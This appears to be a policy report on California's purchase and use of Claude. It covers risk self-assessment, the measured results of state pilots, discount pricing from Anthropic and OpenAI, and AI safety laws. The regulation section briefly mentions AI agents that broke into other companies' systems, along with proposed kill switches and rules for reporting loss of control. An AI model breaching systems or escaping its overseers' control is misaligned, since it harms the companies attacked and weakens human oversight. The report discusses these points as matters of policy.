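In July 2025, the California Department of Technology reminded departments that they may have to notify the unions that represent their staff, or bargain with them, before introducing a tool like Claude. Whether they must depends on how the tool affects the terms and conditions of employment. An optional grammar checker might not change much, but a department that used Claude to set workloads or cut positions could expect to bargain.

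CDT added a labor relations step to the full risk form in August 2025 and included it in the short form a month later. The chief information officer ticks a box confirming that the department's labor relations officer has received and reviewed the assessment. The step applies at every risk level, so a department that only wants to summarize public reports must still involve the labor relations office before it orders.

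The box doesn't show that anyone contacted a union. PS-033 doesn't mention unions, so a purchasing officer who relied on it alone could miss the duty until the form came back for signature. Local governments can skip the form, so they have to remember their obligations to their employees' unions without it.

### What self-assessment speeds up and what it may miss

The main benefit of letting departments rate their own low-risk uses is that they don't have to wait for CDT. Hundreds of offices may want Claude for the same few tasks, and reviewing each request centrally would take time that CDT could spend on the eligibility systems and public chatbots where mistakes do more harm. A department also knows its own work better than CDT does. Two of its officials must certify the risk level, and the department must keep the records for future audits, which gives the officials some reason to be careful.

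A department has an incentive to choose the low rating, since it leads to a shorter form and no wait. Claude could fit the criteria for either low or moderate risk. The rating table, which appears in both forms, lists internal chatbots that help staff find resources and advise them on procedures as moderate-risk. But the short form also lists "Conversational GenAI (e.g., Chatbots)" as a category of low-risk office work, with policy explanations among the examples. Similarly, CDT's definition of ordinary office work includes drafting documents, while the table gives "drafting organizational documents" as a moderate-risk example.

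The form also has a department rate a planned use, but a seat gives an employee a general assistant that can do many other things. An analyst with permission to summarize public reports could paste in a complaint that contains someone's medical history, and the assessment on file would still describe the use as low-risk. CDT's answer is to limit the tool to groups of users who don't handle confidential data, along with policies and training. That would be difficult in an office where the same people handle both confidential and non-confidential material.

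CDT is less likely to catch such problems than it was before PS-033. It reserves the right on both forms to audit low ratings that look doubtful, but it no longer receives the low-risk assessments for SITeS purchases, so it would have to choose which departments to audit from their orders. Outsiders may not be able to check the ratings, because completed forms are confidential and may be exempt from the public records law.

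According to StateScoop, the state said in June that it would evaluate AI deployments case by case and that agencies would remain responsible for accuracy, transparency and privacy. For low-risk uses of Claude, the agency responsible for the deployment also evaluates it. CDT could periodically audit a small sample of these evaluations to find out how reliable they are, at little cost and without delaying orders.

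## What California agencies use Claude for and what is known of the results

The California Governor's Office named five uses of Claude on 29 June. All five were under way before the agreement, so any results they had achieved by then did not come from the half-price seats. The office gave no figures for any of them. The best published measurements are for a use that was not on the list, the Claude-based search tool that went live at the tax department's call center in August 2025.

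### Engaged California

Engaged California is an online platform where people discuss a public issue and the state collects their views. In the first round, in 2025, the state asked people affected by the Los Angeles wildfires about rebuilding. They left more than 2,500 comments and cast 3,977 votes on policy options, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you*. In the second round, the state asked its employees how to make government more efficient.

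The California Office of Data and Innovation's *How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees* describes what AI did in the second round. The paper doesn't name the model, but it was probably Claude, since the governor's office said Claude helped run the platform. Over 10 weeks, 1,469 employees left 2,477 comments. While comments were still arriving, staff could ask the AI about them in plain language, such as how often people mentioned training.

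The team had planned to rank the employees' most popular solutions. It had the AI extract a problem and a solution from each comment so that staff could count the matches, but the comments were too long and tangled. The team dropped the ranking and sorted the comments into 10 themes and 65 subthemes. Researchers labeled a random sample by hand to create the categories, the AI labeled the rest, and data engineers compared its labels with the researchers'. Most comments received four subthemes or fewer, but the AI sometimes applied all 65 to a comment it couldn't classify. The team added detail to the AI's instructions and labeled the remaining difficult cases by hand.

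This is an unusually frank account, though it doesn't give the share of labels the AI got right or the hours it saved. The time saved may have been modest, since one person spending two minutes on each comment could read all 2,477 in about two weeks. AI would be more useful in the third round, on AI and jobs, because that round is open to every Californian.

### Poppy

Poppy is an AI assistant that the California Department of Technology (CDT) built for state employees, who use it to draft documents, summarize material and look up state policy. The state used Claude in developing it. Employees can also choose Claude within Poppy, along with Gemini, GPT and Nova, according to CDT's *Powering business transformation in state government*. Industry Insider's *CDT's AI Assistant, Poppy, Goes Mainstream* reports 10 models in all, so the number of Poppy users doesn't show how many use Claude.

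The pilot began on 29 September 2025 and was free, with a limit of 100 users per department. StateScoop's *Only California state employees can use Poppy, a new AI assistant* reported that Poppy had more than 2,600 users in 66 departments by February 2026, which is about 39 per department. By the end of June the total had grown only to just over 2,700. CDT officials told StateScoop that users felt more efficient and confident. Some users complained that Poppy couldn't do things outside the state's own systems, and the officials said many people asked it questions better suited to a search engine.

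The California Department of Technology (CDT) wrote in its launch notice, *Poppy* (2026), that pilot users had reported saving time on high-volume tasks, but it didn't say how much. In the most enthusiastic testimonial on CDT's website, a water board employee predicts that Poppy will save hundreds of hours.

Poppy, which also gives access to Claude, opened to all state departments on 1 July, two days after Newsom announced the Claude agreement. The California Department of Technology's *TA 26-04* (2026) lists Poppy at $8 per user per month, including a set amount of processing. A half-price Claude seat is assumed to cost $10 per month before usage. Poppy is probably cheaper for an employee who only occasionally wants help with a letter. A programmer has more reason to want a Claude seat, provided it includes Claude Code.

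CDT had also argued against departments buying assistants separately. It asked for $1 million to expand Poppy in a budget request with the same title as the launch notice, the California Department of Technology's *Poppy* (2026). It warned that without the money, agencies would turn to "disparate, off-the-shelf vendor solutions" with too little oversight. Less than five months after its director signed the request in February, CDT was offering departments an off-the-shelf assistant. A central contract with common terms addresses part of that concern, but each department still has to configure and supervise its own Claude seats.

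The request's section on outcomes lists general benefits, such as lower costs and faster adoption, but no measurements. The California Department of Technology said it would monitor demand. In September it began offering departments their own separate versions of Poppy, with control over which models staff can use, according to its *TA 26-10* (2026).

### Motor vehicles, Medicaid and state code

The governor's office said the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) was using Claude to improve customer service and lower wait times. It didn't say whether customers or employees use the tool, or whether the waits are on the phone or in field offices.

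An older DMV slide presentation, Gupta's *Artificial Intelligence*, suggests what the department might be doing. It lists the language-model tools the DMV was considering in about early 2024, none of them specific to Claude, including an assistant for call center agents, a search tool for staff manuals and automatic call summaries. The proposed measures for the agents' assistant were call length, customer satisfaction and the number of people who have to call again. The DMV has already credited its earlier automation with saving more than 364,000 hours, so it should be able to measure Claude's effect too.

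Even less is known about the Department of Health Care Services, which runs the country's largest Medicaid program. In July the California Department of Technology said only that the health agency's internal uses of Claude "support Medicaid administration". It didn't name the tasks, so outsiders can't tell what a good result would be.

Staff use Claude to find security weaknesses in state code, sort them by urgency and fix them. Neither CDT nor the emergency services office said how many weaknesses Claude had found, how many were false alarms, or whether any fixes caused new faults.

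Anthropic wrote in *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) that another state's technology team used Claude to respond to a ransomware attack in eight minutes instead of the usual two to three days. A federal team used Mythos to find and fix a serious flaw that a human tester had missed a month earlier. Anthropic chose these examples and didn't name either government, so they show what is possible but not what California typically gets.

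### The tax department's call center

Officials have described only one measured result from a California use of Claude in any detail, and it comes from the Department of Tax and Fee Administration. The department's tool, SymSoft's Axyom Assist, transcribes a taxpayer's call and removes personal information. It then identifies the caller's question, searches the department's reference material and drafts an answer, which the agent checks before passing it on. Agents don't have to use the tool, and about a quarter of them had started by September 2025.

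The tool saved agents 1.5 percent of their time on calls, or nine seconds on a ten-minute call, according to an initial analysis reported in *In California, an AI Assistant Is Helping Collect Taxes*, a Sacramento Bee article reprinted by Government Technology. The department, whose 120 agents answer about 800,000 questions a year, estimated that the time saved would let them answer more than 10,000 additional calls. Thor Dunn, who runs the call center, considered this a major improvement.

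The tool was also fairly expensive. Hollingsworth (2025) reported in *Experts Urge Caution as State Tax Agencies Deploy Generative AI* that the department's one-year contract cost $444,600. If the tool lets agents answer 10,000 extra calls, the department pays about $44 for each one. The first measured time saving was small, equal to the work of fewer than two of the 120 agents. The tool may still be worthwhile, because some callers who give up waiting also fail to pay their taxes on time, and agents may get faster with practice.

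Accuracy matters at least as much as speed because a taxpayer who gets a wrong answer over the phone may have to pay a penalty. The department excuses taxpayers who relied on incorrect advice only if it gave the advice in writing. According to a December 2024 test report that Hollingsworth obtained, the accuracy of the tool's responses fell by 6 percent in the first phase of testing and rose by 4 percent in the second. Without a starting level, these figures don't show how often the tool was right. The agents who tested it worried that newer colleagues wouldn't notice its mistakes.

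Later claims have been more positive but less specific. At a conference in May 2026, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, said Claude had given the department faster responses, shorter calls and better information. HSJ Chronicle's *Can CA help its workers survive the AI disruption?*, a repost of CalMatters' report on the event, includes no numbers from Fernandez for these improvements.

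The California State Assembly's *Agenda* (2026) for a budget hearing on 28 April includes an item on the state's AI pilots. Legislative staff were still asking about results, and their first question was what the final outcomes of the original five pilots were. One of the five was the tax department's, whose contract was by then a year old. Staff also wrote that legislators often learned about CDT's work only after the fact.

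### What followed the agreement

The clearest new use of Claude since June is AskCA, a digital assistant for the public that Newsom announced on 9 September 2026. It is the kind of guide to services, organized around life events, that Newsom's March order called for. The Office of Data and Innovation developed AskCA, which is a prototype, and the state asked residents to help test it. StateScoop's *California launches AI assistant to help residents navigate state services* reported that it uses Claude and that state experts help check its answers against verified sources.

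The state's human resources department planned to use the same technology on its jobs website from 30 September. A job seeker would upload a résumé and receive a list of the types of state job that match it. Stanford's RegLab, a research group, is helping to measure AskCA's performance, according to the California Governor's Office (2026). This is an improvement on the earlier uses, which do not appear to have had outside measurement from the prototype stage.

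AskCA followed the half-price agreement but may owe little to it, since a public service built on the model doesn't need seats for employees.

The August progress report from Newsom's office repeated three of the uses from June almost word for word and gave no count of seats, departments or cities. It did give figures for other projects. A pilot that combined job postings from several departments cut the time spent screening and interviewing candidates by 75 percent, and 15,000 taxpayers had used a new quick filing tool, saving 900 hours. Six weeks was too soon to expect results from newly ordered Claude seats, but the DMV and the other agencies had been using Claude for longer than that.

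Anthropic said in October that about 500 federal, state and local government organizations in the United States used Claude. That total doesn't show how many are in California or how many people in each organization use Claude. CDT could publish a figure for California from the order forms it receives.

### What trials in other governments found

Several governments have tested AI assistants on their own staff, mostly by asking participants how much time they saved. In Pennsylvania's yearlong trial, 175 employees in 14 agencies used ChatGPT, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration's Generative AI Pilot*. Nearly half had never used it before. More than 85 percent had a positive experience, and participants reported saving an average of 95 minutes a day, about a fifth of an eight-hour day. Carnegie Mellon researchers assisted with the trial, according to Pluribus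 News, but the employees estimated the time savings themselves.

A fifth of the working day is more than ten times the 1.5 percent that California's tax department found. Differences in the work explain some of the gap, since an assistant can draft a whole memo but can't make a caller talk faster. How the savings were measured probably matters too. An employee who estimates a saving has to guess how long the task would have taken without AI, and may not count the time spent correcting the result.

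*Utah's Journey Implementing Gemini Across State Government*, by InnovateUS, reports that participants in Utah's 2024 pilot of Google's Gemini averaged 34.5 prompts over four weeks, fewer than two per working day. In the survey, 79 percent reported saving one to five hours a week, but those answers came from high-volume users, who made up only about a quarter of participants. The average saving across a whole department would probably be smaller.

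Utah also tested Claude itself. For four weeks in early 2026, 34 developers in 10 state agencies used Claude Code. Afterward, 71 percent estimated that it had saved them at least 20 hours, and about 29 percent estimated more than 40. These figures come from Anthropic's *How Claude Code could help reshape Utah government*, a sponsored article on Axios in which two Utah officials answered questions. Utah's AI director, Christian Napier, described the result as a 25 percent saving in time. Over four 40-hour weeks, that would be 40 hours, more than most of the developers estimated.

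The Utah figures are self-reported and come from a small group. The published results include no comparison with developers who worked without Claude and no information on code quality. Napier warned in Government Technology's *An AI ‘Magic Moment’ Accelerates IT Development in Utah* that it is easy to use such tools irresponsibly and build "really buggy solutions".

A much larger British trial produced a similar estimate. More than 1,000 technical staff in 50 government departments each saved almost an hour a day, or about 28 working days a year, according to the UK government's *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year*. They used coding assistants from Microsoft, GitHub and Google between November 2024 and February 2025, according to ITPro's *UK government programmers trialed AI coding assistants from Microsoft, GitHub, and Google*. Utah's 20 hours in four weeks is also an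 hour per working day. The two trials make a saving of about an hour a day plausible for government programmers, but they don't show what a benefits clerk or policy analyst would save.

If an employee's time costs the state $50 an hour and a half-price seat costs $15 a month, including $5 of usage, the seat pays for itself by saving 18 minutes a month. For light office use, cost therefore matters less than whether the work is accurate and whether the public notices any improvement.

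### What California would have to publish

Like most states, California has little evidence of what its use of AI has achieved. In April 2026, the *Government AI Landscape Analysis* by Code for America, a nonprofit that helps governments improve their technology, rated the 50 states and Washington, D.C., on four stages of AI adoption. The last stage, impact, covers whether a state measures results and learns from them. The analysis put 29 of the 51 in the lowest category for impact and none in the highest. California was in the second-lowest, "Developing", below seven others that included Maryland, Pennsylvania, Texas and Utah. It scored better on preparation and pilots.

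Code for America had so little public data on results that it often rated a state's ability to measure them instead. California's rating therefore doesn't mean that its AI projects work worse than Maryland's. The study also found that states evaluate pilots more carefully than the systems they later use widely, which is a risk for California now that it has moved from $1 tests to a statewide contract. Code for America isn't fully independent of Anthropic, since StateScoop reported that the two began working together in May on a tool for food assistance caseworkers.

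California leaves evaluation to the individual departments. The State of California's *Supporting a GenAI-ready State Workforce* (2025) makes each department's leaders responsible for judging the outcomes of their own AI projects. That is sensible, because the DMV knows more about its queues than CDT does, but it can leave the state without comparable figures. The following would make it possible to judge the main uses:

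| Use | Figures the state would need to publish |
|---|---|
| Claude seats | Seats ordered and people active each month, by department, with seats moved from older contracts counted separately; total cost, including usage |
| Poppy | Active users, the share of requests that go to Claude, and time saved on a few standard tasks |
| Motor vehicles | Wait times, call lengths and repeat calls before and after staff began using Claude |
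| Medicaid | What the task is, how long it took before and after, and the error rate |
| Code security | Confirmed weaknesses, false alarms, time to fix them, and fixes that caused new faults |
| Engaged California | How often the AI's labels matched the researchers' |
| Tax call center | Accuracy in a sample of checked answers, time per call, and calls abandoned |
| AskCA | How often people reached the right service, including people who don't speak English well |

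To measure Claude's effect, the state would need figures from before and after, and a comparison group such as similar offices that don't yet have Claude. Without the comparison, a fall in DMV waits might be due to the department hiring more staff or moving a service online. Finding a comparison group is fairly easy for now, because departments order at different times under the agreement and those that order later can serve as the comparison. It will get harder as more departments buy seats, and the state can't measure an office's performance before Claude retroactively unless someone kept the records.

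## September to December 2026: the federal discount and the OpenAI agreement

When Newsom announced the half-price seats in June, federal agencies were getting Claude for almost nothing, under an offer that excluded states and cities. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI had made national offers that included state and local governments. California had also signed an agreement with OpenAI that discounted far more of a department's bill than its Claude agreement did.

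### The $1 offer for federal agencies

In August 2025 GSA described the price of Claude as $1 per agency for up to a year. The offer covered Claude for Enterprise, Claude for Government (a version for sensitive but unclassified work) and technical support. In later lists of its government-wide discounts, a program called OneGov, GSA gave the price as $1 per user. An agency buying Claude for 50,000 employees would pay $1 under the first description and $50,000 under the second. Either is far less than the $12 million a year that 50,000 seats would cost at $20 a month.

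Other AI companies made similar offers to federal agencies. GSA's *OneGov IT* lists ChatGPT at $1 per agency, Google's Gemini at 47 cents and xAI's Grok at 42 cents.

In early May 2026, Anthropic's offer was due to end on 10 August, according to GSA's *OneGov Agreements* (2026). GSA then moved the date to 30 September, and Will (2026) reported a further extension to 31 October in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*.

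The May list is also evidence that civilian agencies could still buy Claude despite the Pentagon dispute. A court had by then blocked President Trump's directive against Anthropic, and the designation still in force applied only to the Pentagon.

Many federal civilian agencies used Claude, although some had dropped it in March. Anthropic said in October that usage across these agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year and that Claude for Government had about eight times as many weekly users as in February. The company gave no starting figures, so the growth may have started from a small base. Wilkinson (2026) wrote in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that Anthropic's relationship with officials outside the Pentagon appeared solid, and linked to a report on a contract that the Department of Health and Human Services had awarded the company without competition.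 GSA signed a new agreement with Anthropic a month after the appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation.

### OpenAI's terms of 10 September

OpenAI was the first of these companies to replace its nominal price with a long-term discount. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), buyers pay no monthly fee, which is usually $15 per user, and half the normal rate for usage, with no minimum commitment. The offer runs from 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028. OpenAI extended it to state, local and tribal governments, and added half-price access to Daybreak Blue, its service for cyber defenders.

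In GSA's announcement, Laura Stanton, who was running its purchasing arm, said agencies had wanted to try AI before committing to a long purchase. Now that they were building AI into their operations, she said, paying for what they used was "the next logical step." The change also suited OpenAI, which would start earning money from customers it had served for $1 per agency.

According to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), the protections GSA obtained in return include most-favored pricing, a requirement that OpenAI supply data on usage and savings, and a review of progress after one year. A most-favored clause generally entitles a buyer to any better price the seller gives a comparable customer. If this one covers sales to states, OpenAI would have had a strong reason not to offer California more than 50 percent off.

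### Anthropic's new federal agreement

Anthropic followed on 27 October, four days before its $1 offer was due to end. Its new agreement with GSA takes 40 percent off Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and the API for programmers. Agencies could buy directly from Anthropic at that discount immediately, and through cloud providers in the following months. The agreement has no minimum spend, and state, local, tribal and territorial governments can take part.

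The agreement may matter most to California departments with sensitive data. It explicitly includes Claude for Government, which is authorized at the High level of FedRAMP, the federal security review for cloud services. Claude Enterprise was still under review for the Moderate level in October. A department that needs the government version would have to check whether the state contract includes it.

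### California's agreement with OpenAI

OpenAI and California announced their agreement on 4 December, three days after CDT finalized it and a few weeks after the state's attorney general sued OpenAI. State and local bodies pay no monthly fee for ChatGPT Enterprise and half the normal rate for usage, with no minimum number of seats. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access for California's public servants* presents the agreement as a way to spend less time on administrative tasks. Faisal reported that the agreement also covers OpenAI's API.

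OpenAI had offered the same terms, including the price, to state and local governments across the country since September, as Constantin noted. California made buying simpler. A department can now order ChatGPT through SITeS, as it can Claude, without having to work out how to use a federal agreement. OpenAI scheduled a buyers' information session for 10 December, according to Newsroom America.

| Offer | Who can buy | Seat fee | Usage | Minimum order | End date |
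|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude through GSA, August 2025 | Federal agencies | $1 per agency or per user | No separate charge listed | None listed | 31 October 2026, after extensions |
| Claude through California, June 2026 | California state and local bodies | 50% off | No discount announced | Not announced | Not announced |
| ChatGPT through GSA, September 2026 | Federal, state, local and tribal governments | None (normally $15 a month) | 50% off | None | 31 December 2028 |
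| Claude through GSA, October 2026 | Federal, state, local, tribal and territorial governments | Unclear | 40% off | None | January 2029 |
| ChatGPT through California, December 2026 | California state and local bodies | None | 50% off | None | Not announced |

On these terms, ChatGPT would be much cheaper than Claude for an employee whose work would cost $30 a month at either company's normal rates. The department would pay $15 for ChatGPT and $40 for Claude, assuming a Claude seat costs $10 after the discount. But the same work may not cost the same at both companies' normal rates, because they set their own token prices and their models may use different numbers of tokens for the same job. A department would have to run some of its own work through both assistants to find out which is cheaper, and would also want to know which did the work better.

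### Which Claude offer is cheaper for a California department

A California department that wants Claude can now choose between two discounts. Let *f* be the normal monthly seat fee and *u* the normal cost of one person's monthly usage. If the state offer halves only the seat fee, the monthly cost per person is 0.5*f* + *u*. If the federal offer takes 40 percent off both the seat fee and usage, the cost is 0.6(*f* + *u*).

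Under the federal offer, the department pays 0.1*f* more for the seat and saves 0.4*u* on usage, so the offer is cheaper once *u* is more than a quarter of *f*. With a $20 seat, the break-even point is $5 of usage a month.

Five dollars buys a fair amount of light office work. Runbear, a software vendor, lists Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. At roughly 500 tokens a page, a 300-page report is 150,000 tokens, so Claude can read it for 30 cents and write a 1,000-token summary for another cent. Someone who summarizes 16 such reports a month just about reaches the break-even point, though a programmer could pass it in a day.

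Both assumptions need checking against the contracts. The first is probably right, because the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2026) specified a discount "per seat". If the discount also covers usage, the state offer costs 0.5(*f* + *u*) and is always cheaper than 40 percent off the same bill.

The second assumption is less certain. Anthropic described a discount on Claude Enterprise "across every product surface", which could include the seat fee. But GSA's *Buy SI* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), a price list updated on 25 November, describes the same offer as a "40% discount on tokens", and Wilkinson also described it as a discount on token-based usage. A department might therefore pay the full seat fee, or possibly none if GSA's switch to charging for consumption removed it, as it did for ChatGPT. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention waiving the fee.

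The table shows what each reading would mean for a department with 100 employees who each use $30 worth of tokens a month.

| Terms | Monthly cost per person | Yearly bill for the department | When it is cheaper than the state offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| State offer: seat half price, usage full price | 0.5*f* + *u* = $40 | $48,000 | |
| Federal offer: 40% off seat and usage | 0.6(*f* + *u*) = $30 | $36,000 | Usage above $5 a month |
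| Federal offer: 40% off usage, seat full price | *f* + 0.6*u* = $38 | $45,600 | Usage above $25 a month |
| Federal offer: 40% off usage, no seat fee | 0.6*u* = $18 | $21,600 | Always |

This department would save between $2,400 and $26,400 a year under the federal offer, depending on which of the three readings is right, though the smallest saving might not be worth the trouble. To use the federal discount, the department would have to buy through GSA's catalog or a reseller and would probably have to follow the state's regular AI purchasing rules instead of the shorter SITeS procedure. For an office where people use Claude a few times a week, the state offer is still easier to use and may also be cheaper.

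Departments can answer the question for the state offer by reading Anthropic's SITeS contract. For the federal offer, they would need a written quote that lists the seat fee and the token price separately.

CDT could also spare departments the comparison by asking Anthropic to include the 40 percent usage discount in the state contract. Anthropic has already agreed to give that discount to any state that buys through GSA, so it would struggle to argue that California should pay more under its own contract. In the example above, a half-price seat with 40 percent off usage would cost $28 a month instead of the current $40.

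### From paying by seat to paying for usage

All three agreements signed since September discount usage, while California's Claude agreement discounts seats. This reflects the industry's move to usage pricing. Anthropic used to sell large customers standard seats for $40 a month and premium seats for $200, according to Forrester's *Anthropic's Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers*. Those prices included usage, so they made sense only if most people used a small fraction of what they had paid for. Then customers began running AI agents and automated scripts, which can use far more tokens than a person typing questions.

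Anthropic began renewing some large customers' contracts on usage-based terms in November 2025 and introduced the single $20 seat in February 2026, according to The State of AI's summary of reporting by The Register. CDT was preparing and negotiating its contracts over the same months, so a discount on Claude seats was probably worth less when the talks ended than when CDT began planning them.

Other companies made similar changes in April. OpenAI started charging by the token for Codex, its coding tool, and GitHub tightened usage limits on its Copilot assistant, according to IT Brief New Zealand. IT Brief added that charging for usage might let Anthropic sign larger contracts without first securing enough computing power for unlimited use.

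The main drawback for a government department is that it no longer knows the cost when it sets its budget. Under the old plan, a department with 100 standard seats could expect to pay $48,000 for the year. Now the bill depends on how often staff use the assistant, what they ask it to do and which model they choose. The research firm Gartner, which Wilkinson cited, blamed this partly on sellers not being open enough about how they count and bill tokens. The consultancy Analysys Mason (2026) calls the result "AI bill shock" and attributes it to the spread of agents combined with the switch to usage pricing.

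A percentage discount only partly protects a department from higher bills. The State of AI reported that one new model split the same text into up to 35 percent more tokens than its predecessor, and that some developers' bills rose by as much as 27 percent although the listed price stayed the same. With a 27 percent increase, a department with 40 percent off usage would pay 76 percent of the original full price, losing more than a third of its discount. But prices also fall, and Runbear reported that Anthropic recently halved what it charges for Sonnet 5.5 to reread text it has already processed.

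Usage pricing has an advantage for departments that are unsure how many people will want the tool. Anthropic bills Enterprise seats annually, so a half-price seat that nobody uses still costs $120 a year, while a ChatGPT account with no monthly fee costs nothing until someone uses it. A department can therefore give everyone access cheaply and see who finds it helpful, provided it caps spending before sending invitations.

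Caps make the bill more predictable, but staff may lose access before the month ends. A better approach is to steer routine work to cheaper models. Since October, Anthropic has offered Enterprise customers an "Efficient mode" that does this, and administrators can decide which models each group of employees may use. OpenAI promised government buyers usage estimates and spending controls. GSA recommends that agencies start with a small group, set limits and review their usage regularly. A few weeks of usage data gathered this way would give a department a much better basis for its budget than the number of seats.

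### What happens when promotional prices end

Wilkinson reported in October that federal agencies were dealing with "dependency on promotional pricing". An agency that gets an assistant for $1 has little reason to ask whether it is worth the normal price. By the time the offer ends, staff have learned to use the product and may have built it into their daily work, which makes it harder to give up.

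The increase can be steep. Suppose a federal agency paid $1 each for 1,000 employees to use Claude for a year, with usage included. If each employee uses $20 worth of tokens a month, the agency would pay $144,000 a year for the same usage at 40 percent off, plus any seat fees. Anthropic estimates that the new agreement will save the government $1 billion. If all of that comes from the 40 percent discount, government customers would have to use $2.5 billion worth of Claude at normal prices and pay $1.5 billion for it.

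GSA says its AI agreements have saved about $1.4 billion while expanding access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees, a saving of about $400 per employee. It presumably calculated this by comparing what agencies paid with normal prices. If so, the real saving was smaller, because many agencies would not have bought so many licenses at those prices.

Short extensions make planning even harder. Google's 47-cent offer for Gemini was due to end on 30 September, then on 15 November, and GSA now lists it as available until February 2027. An agency can't easily choose between Gemini and a rival without knowing what Gemini will cost in the spring.

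There is still a reasonable case for promotional prices. They let agencies test products cheaply, which Stanton said was the purpose of OneGov, and an agency that measured the benefits during its trial year can judge whether the new price is worth paying. The new discounts also last more than two years, and the discounted prices are much closer to what the companies normally charge, so buyers face a smaller increase when the discounts end. For ChatGPT, the usage rate would still double and a $15 monthly fee would return.

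California departments are less exposed than federal agencies were because they have paid a substantial part of the normal price from the start. At list prices, losing the Claude discount would cost them $10 per seat per month. The greater risk is in systems that departments build on a company's API, since replacing the model behind a public service requires new testing and perhaps a new risk assessment. CDT can limit this risk by keeping several suppliers under contract and finding out early what each will charge on renewal. The timing may make this harder, because the federal discounts on ChatGPT and Claude end around the start of 2029, and California's Claude contract would come up for renewal about six months later if it has the three-year term that CDT originally proposed.

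## Regulating AI companies while buying from them

California regulates the AI companies it negotiates discounts with. Newsom had spent nearly two years deciding how strictly to regulate Anthropic and its rivals before he announced half-price Claude, and he made several more decisions about them in the following months.

### SB 1047 and SB 53

In August 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. It would have made the state's biggest AI companies adopt security measures to protect the public, according to The Verge's *California governor vetoes major AI safety bill*. Developers of the most expensive models would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. The attorney general could have sued a company whose model did serious harm.

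Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not people used them for anything risky, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. Silicon Valley and some leading Democrats had opposed the bill, according to *A delicate balance*, by the law firm Linklaters. Newsom signed 17 other AI bills that season, including some on deepfakes and watermarking.

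Anthropic gave SB 1047 lukewarm support. It asked for changes in July 2024, and after the legislature made several of them, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he wasn't certain. OpenAI opposed the bill.

Wiener returned in 2025 with a narrower bill, SB 53. It was meant to stop people from using powerful models for catastrophes such as building a bioweapon or shutting down a bank system, according to AP's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Landmark Bill Creating AI Safety Measures* (2025). Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The signing ended a lobbying battle with companies including OpenAI and Meta, according to *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law*, a news report reposted by meetrajeshwar (2025).

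The law took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on large developers of the most powerful models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which must:

- publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally
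- report critical safety incidents to the same office, normally within 15 days
- refrain from punishing employees who raise serious safety concerns

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. The law doesn't set a minimum level of safety for models, and it doesn't require the outside audits that SB 1047 would have. Anthropic had published its own safety policy in 2023, so it had less to change than a company without one. Its endorsement of SB 53 is therefore weak evidence that it would welcome stricter rules.

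### The 2026 measures on workers and safety

On 21 May 2026, five weeks before the Claude agreement, Newsom signed Executive Order N-6-26 on AI and jobs. According to the law firm Weintraub's *Governor Newsom Signs Executive Order Requiring New Oversight on AI’s Impact* (2026), it required state agencies to research and propose policies on subjects including severance pay, retraining, worker ownership of companies and ways to give more people a share in the wealth AI creates. The agencies had 180 days, until 17 November, to recommend changes to the state's layoff-notice law so that the notices could serve as an early warning, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026).

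Newsom also wanted a dashboard showing AI's effect on different industries. The Next Web reported that California launched an AI job-loss tracker in the week before the Claude announcement. The tracker was probably that dashboard or a first version of it.

Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Labor Federation, welcomed the May order but said "it's not enough to just study the issue," according to Piedmont Exedra's *After AI layoffs, Newsom orders state government to find ways* (2026). The previous fall, Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have stopped businesses from firing or disciplining people based solely on an automated decision. Union leaders cited that veto as one reason they threatened to withhold support from a presidential campaign.

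Newsom signed a similar measure on 30 September 2026, his last day to act on bills as governor. The unions got seven of the nine AI bills they had pushed for, according to Johnson's *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (2026). The two he vetoed would have protected health care workers. Employers now have to disclose when AI causes a mass layoff and can't use surveillance tools in workplace bathrooms, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Gonzalez praised four of the new laws as a model for the country.

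Most of these laws regulate employers that use AI. They show that Newsom was willing to restrict AI at work, but they are weak evidence of how he treats the companies that develop it. Two other September laws are more relevant to Anthropic. One requires companies that operate AI chatbots to assess the risks before releasing them, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The other sets up a system for certifying independent organizations that review AI models for safety. Newsom separately asked for advice on whether to require developers to hire these reviewers, so the law apparently doesn't require it.

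He did so on 18 September, after a series of incidents in which AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into other companies' systems. In the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise on four possible changes to state law:

- placing independent reviewers inside the large developers' offices for periodic audits
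- having outsiders verify the safety documents that developers must already file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works
- widening the definition of a reportable incident to cover more cases in which a company loses control of its AI

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, had included both a kill switch and outside audits. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) described his order as reviving parts of that bill. But Newsom had asked only for recommendations, and any change to the law would have to go through the legislature, probably after he leaves office in January 2027.

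### Whether a customer can be a strict regulator

A state that relies on Claude may hesitate to pass a rule that would raise Claude's price, delay a new version or prompt Anthropic to withdraw a product. This could happen without any improper deal, because an official whose department had spent a year building Claude into its work would have a reason to prefer milder rules.

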